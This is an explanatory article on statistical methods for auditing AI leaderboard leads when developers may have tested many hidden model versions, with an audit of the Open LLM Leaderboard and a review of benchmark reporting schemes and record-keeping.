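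Next, the auditor assumes that every hidden version is exactly as good as the rival. This makes a lucky lead more likely than any other assumption under which the developer has no real advantage, because weaker versions would be less likely to produce one.

The auditor then needs two correlations: ρ, between the scores of any two hidden versions, and β, between a hidden version and the rival. Together they determine how strongly the versions' leads over the rival move together:

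r = 1 − (1 − ρ) / (2(1 − β))

If all the scores were independent, r would still be 0.5, because every lead subtracts the same rival's score. If the rival scored low by chance, all the leads are too large.

One can write each lead, measured in standard errors, as √r·H + √(1−r)·ε, where H is luck that all the versions share and ε is a version's own luck. For any given H, the leads are independent, so the chance that at least one of them exceeds z is

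p = average over H of { 1 − [Φ((z − √r·H) / √(1 − r))]ᵏ }

Here Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below x. The auditor raises k until p exceeds 5%. The last value of k before that is the largest number of hidden versions for which the lead is still statistically significant at the 5% level. Repeating the calculation for other values of ρ gives a curve showing how this number depends on ρ.

If the curve shows 17 versions at a correlation of 0.56, for example, the lead counts as evidence as long as the developer tried at most 17 versions and every pair had a correlation of at least 0.56. The curve doesn't show how many versions the developer tried. The condition applies to every pair, not the average, because one very different version among many near-copies can leave the average correlation high while still giving the developer another chance of a lucky score.

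### Why 27 versions can count as 5

Yang and Chen use 27 versions as their reference case because that is the number of private Llama 4 variants tested on Chatbot Arena. The table shows how large a lead must be if a developer tried 27 versions and β is 0.5. The last column gives the number of independent attempts that would require the same lead.

| Lowest correlation between versions | Lead needed, in standard errors | Equivalent independent attempts |
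|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |

An independent attempt has a 0.37% chance of producing a lead above 2.68 by luck. The chance that at least one of 14 independent attempts does so is 1 − 0.9963¹⁴, or about 5%, and for 27 it is 9.5%. For 27 versions with a correlation of 0.56, it is only 5%, because the luck they share gives the developer no extra chances.

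An auditor who knows nothing about the correlation can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of attempts. It is valid for any correlation but stricter than necessary. For 27 versions, it requires a lead of 2.90 standard errors.

### Measuring correlation on the ranked score

It is easy to use the wrong correlation. Yang and Chen trained five variants of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and tested them on MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects, and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. The variants' results had a correlation of about 0.90 across all the questions together. But if a leaderboard ranks models by the average of their two test scores, the relevant correlation is between those averages, and it was only 0.46.

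| | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 14,042 | 1,319 |
| Share of all questions | 91% | 9% |
| Share of the noise variance in the average score | 9% | 91% |
| Correlation between variants | 0.94 | 0.40 |

The average gives both tests equal weight, but GSM8K has about a tenth as many questions, so its score is much noisier. Nearly all the noise in the average comes from GSM8K, where the variants often disagree. Weighting each test's correlation by its share of the noise gives roughly 0.91 × 0.40 + 0.09 × 0.94 = 0.45, close to the measured value. An auditor who mistakenly used a correlation of 0.90 would treat the 27 variants as about 4 independent attempts instead of about 17.

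The answer also depends on what counts as luck. The correlation is 0.46 if a repeat of the test would use different questions from the same subjects. It rises to 0.92 if the mix of MMLU subjects could change too, because the variants are strong and weak in the same subjects. An auditor therefore has to state what could change in a repeat of the test before calculating anything.

In three other sets of 20 variants, each made by ordinary fine-tuning (further training) of a larger open model, the typical correlation on the average score was 0.52 to 0.58. Ten variants trained on people's preferences between answers stayed much closer to the original model and to one another, with a correlation of 0.81. On Chatbot Arena, the correlation between models from the same provider was close to zero, partly because each model receives its own votes. The correction for hidden versions is therefore largest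 on Chatbot Arena, which is also where researchers have documented them best.

### What the audit found

Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a retired ranking of open models on the website Hugging Face. Its first edition ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. They used question-level results for 395 models to examine 394 leads between neighbouring models from different providers.

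In 391 of the 394 comparisons between neighbouring models, the lead was too small to count as evidence even if nobody had tested a hidden version. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. This is partly because neighbours on a crowded leaderboard are bound to have similar scores, so the result doesn't show that the ranking is wrong about models far apart. The comparisons also overlap, since most models appear in two of them. But a developer that advertises being one place above a rival usually has no statistical basis for claiming a better model, even before any correction for selection.

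The three remaining leads belonged to the models in first, second and third place. With 27 hidden versions and a correlation of at least 0.56, the leads of the first- and third-placed models were no longer supported. The second-placed model was so similar to its rival that the formula didn't apply, but its lead passed the Bonferroni correction.

The first-placed model led by about 1.05 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.40, so z was 2.61. A single version with no real advantage would get a lead at least this large 0.45% of the time. By the Bonferroni correction, the lead remains significant at the 5% level with up to 11 hidden versions (0.05/0.0045), whatever the correlation between them. The table shows how many more versions are possible before the lead loses significance if the auditor assumes they were similar.

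| Assumed lowest correlation | Hidden versions the lead survives | After allowing for errors in the auditor's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

The last column is stricter because the auditor has to estimate the standard error and β from the winner's own answers, and a developer that picks the luckiest version may also have picked one for which these estimates are too favorable. By this stricter test, the lead holds up against 27 hidden versions only if their correlation was at least 0.85. Among 12 families of public models on the same leaderboard, even the most closely related family had members whose correlation was as low as 0.79. First place therefore holds up if the developer tried five versions, but probably not if it tried twenty.

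The evidence was stronger for a model in fourth place on the leaderboard's second edition. It led its neighbour by 3.01 standard errors, which passed every form of the test with 27 hidden versions. The lead would pass the Bonferroni correction alone with up to 38 hidden versions, so the auditor doesn't need to know the correlation.

The method can't show whether either developer tested hidden versions. A lead that fails may still be real, and one that passes shows only that at least one of the developer's versions beats the rival. That version may not be the one on the leaderboard. However, the same threshold limits the overall chance of approving a submitted model that isn't better to 5%, if the method's assumptions hold.

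The most restrictive assumption is that the developer settled on its set of versions before it saw any benchmark scores. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a developer that studies each score, trains a new version to fix the weaknesses and tests again, which is an ordinary way to develop software. The method also doesn't correct for test questions in the training data or for the developer's choice of which rival to compare itself with.

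### When the criterion comes after the choice

An auditor who sees every version can still miss selection if the developer explains its choice afterwards. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem for automated decisions in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have to be different for the decision to change. A decision often has many true counterfactual explanations, and whoever provides one can choose among them.

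In their example, a lender's model rejects a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The lender has five valid explanations, including these two:

| What would have led to approval | Features changed | Distance from her application |
|---|---|---|
| Earning €3,000 more and being a man | 2 | 1.044 |
| Earning €1,000 more, having a permanent job and being a year older | 3 | 1.025 |

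The lender's real rule is to give the explanation with the fewest changes. That is the first explanation, which would reveal that the model uses gender. The lender gives the second instead and tells the auditor that its rule is to minimise the distance, a standard measure that puts all the features on a common scale and combines the changes. The second explanation ranks first of the five by that rule, so an auditor who repeats the calculation will find no mistake, even with the full list. The lender cherry-picked because it chose the rule after seeing which explanation the rule would favour, but the auditor cannot tell this from the list.

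Hinns and colleagues also tested what auditors could detect with three levels of access to the process. Even with full access, cherry-picked explanations could be hard to distinguish from honest ones. Scores on the usual quality measures often varied more among valid explanations than they changed through cherry-picking. The researchers therefore recommend reproducible, standardised procedures over attempts to detect selection afterwards.

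The same thing could happen with benchmarks. A developer with ten versions of a model might choose one to promote, notice that it has the best average in maths and coding, and then announce that average as its criterion. An auditor could not detect this from a complete log of all ten versions, but could by comparing the announced criterion with one reliably dated before the first scored run.

### Records that would make an audit possible

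The auditor of a leaderboard score would need four kinds of record.

| Record | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| A log of every scored run, with its date, version, settings and result | Check the declared number of versions and see whether new ones followed each score |
| The number of versions tried | Replace the curve's unknown number with an actual one |
| The set of candidates and the criterion for choosing, both fixed before the first scored run | Rule out a criterion that the developer named afterwards |
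| Item-level results, showing which questions each version got right | Calculate the correlations and standard errors instead of assuming them |

These records depend on one another. Yang and Chen suggest that a leaderboard's operator ask for the number of candidates and a record of how the developer finalized the set of candidates before receiving any feedback. They warn that the number alone proves little. An operator with every candidate's item-level results can calculate a correction for that particular set, and this correction will typically be smaller than one based on the worst case.

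Public submission histories are a poor substitute for these records. The Open LLM Leaderboard's history contains 10,019 submissions from 1,663 organisations, of which 68% submitted at least two models and 3.2% submitted at least 27. But the base model field is blank in about 84% of entries, so an auditor often can't tell which submissions are variants of one another.

The history also leaves out anything developers ran on their own computers, so no leaderboard can keep a complete log for a public benchmark. To get a complete log, the operator has to keep the questions hidden and run every test itself, or an auditor has to inspect the developer's systems.

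### What guidance and reporting schemes ask for

Four recent efforts cover parts of this list, and all of them are voluntary. The US standards agency, NIST, released a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide is mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI, including developers. In it, NIST asks them to define their objectives and select benchmarks to match, then covers how to run the evaluation and report the results. Setting the objective first makes it harder to pick a benchmark for its flattering result.

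The most specific advice on selection is in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, from July 2026. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, and it wrote the document for outside organisations that test models. Its guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, and still linked to the draft in July. It recommends that evaluators:

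- record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones;
- tune prompts and settings on different questions from those behind the reported score;
- keep full logs, including those of any LLM judge, and label each run as debugging, development or final.

As a starting point, the network suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. It calls failing to separate the two sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. It also calls preregistration best practice, but only in its glossary. Preregistration means that evaluators agree on their experiments before they begin.

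These measures would expose an evaluator that tried ten prompts and reported the best, but not a developer that tried ten models and gave the evaluator only one, because the evaluator can record only what it receives.

The other two efforts organise results that others have published. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a common file format and a public database, which held more than 200,000 results by May 2026. Each run gets its own permanent record. Contributors can correct or retract a record openly but can't quietly replace it, and repeated or conflicting runs stay visible. An optional file holds item-level results. These features would help an auditor, but a developer can still leave out the runs it doesn't like.

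The database requires few fields so that it can accept older and incomplete results. Many records therefore lack basic details. On average, only 23% of records give the temperature setting when each of the database's 31 source formats counts equally.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines run records from Every Eval Ever with information about benchmarks and models, and shows readers what information is missing. Its reporting framework includes preregistration and held-out test data. There is a field for a link to a preregistered plan, but 0.0% of the 635 benchmarks had such a link.

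They also checked whether each result came with the basic settings needed to repeat the test, two for ordinary benchmarks and five for agent benchmarks. At least one was missing for 96.5% of results. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had published results. The developers' reports gave none of these settings, while the outsiders' reports gave 17% of them on average. Without the settings, an outsider can't rerun the test to see whether the score was lucky, though their absence doesn't prove selection.

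| Scheme | Status in 2026 | Most useful against selection | What an auditor may still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Public draft, voluntary | Objectives set before the choice of benchmark | Any means of making developers comply |
| International network's guide | Published in July, voluntary | Records of discarded settings; separate questions for tuning | The developer's unreleased versions |
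| Batzner and colleagues' database | Running, voluntary | Permanent records; optional item-level results | Runs that nobody contributes |
| Reuel and colleagues' cards | Running, voluntary | A visible field for preregistration | Plans to put in that field |

The schemes have made it easier to store and compare records, but none can make a developer disclose how many versions it scored. Reuel and colleagues deliberately avoid grades and pass marks, and only show which information is missing. A leaderboard or a large customer could require developers to disclose the number of versions scored as a condition of listing or purchase.

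### Cost, confidentiality and small developers

Storing item-level results costs far less than rerunning tests to check them. If every answer is marked only right or wrong, the results of 27 versions on the 28,659 questions in the leaderboard audit would fit into about 100 kilobytes. Batzner and colleagues estimate conservatively that rerunning everything in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, even without the expense of agents, repeated runs and human graders.

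Reserving questions for tuning also makes the final score less precise. If an evaluator uses only a quarter of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions for the final score, the score of a model with 77% accuracy will have noise of about 6 percentage points instead of 3. The network notes that the number of tuning questions matters more than their share, so an evaluator with a small benchmark could tune on a different one and keep all 198 questions for the score. The network doesn't say which practices evaluators should prioritize when they can't adopt them all.

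Confidentiality is a more serious objection. A log of unreleased models could reveal a company's plans to its competitors, and Batzner and colleagues expect some labs to leave out details of proprietary systems. Item-level results can also help developers work out the answers to a hidden test. An operator or auditor can reduce both risks by keeping the log private and publishing only the number of versions, the criterion and the resulting curve. To calculate the correlations, the auditor needs to know only which questions each version got right, not what the questions were. But the public then has to trust the auditor, who has to trust that the log is complete.

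Documentation could burden small developers most, since they may have nobody to spare for it. Reuel and colleagues argue that forms and checklists duplicate work and that few people have filled them in. Software can do much of this work. Every Eval Ever includes converters for the output of three widely used evaluation programs, so a developer that already uses one of them has little to type. A developer with two versions also keeps a much shorter log than one with fifty.

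Small developers may even gain from such records. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the third-placed model led the next model by 1.81 standard errors. That lead is enough if the developer made one attempt, but it fails every correction if the developer may have made three or more. A developer that made only one attempt can keep its claim if it can prove this, but without a log it looks the same as a developer hiding 26 other attempts. A leaderboard that wants to treat small developers fairly should therefore start the log for them before the first scored run.
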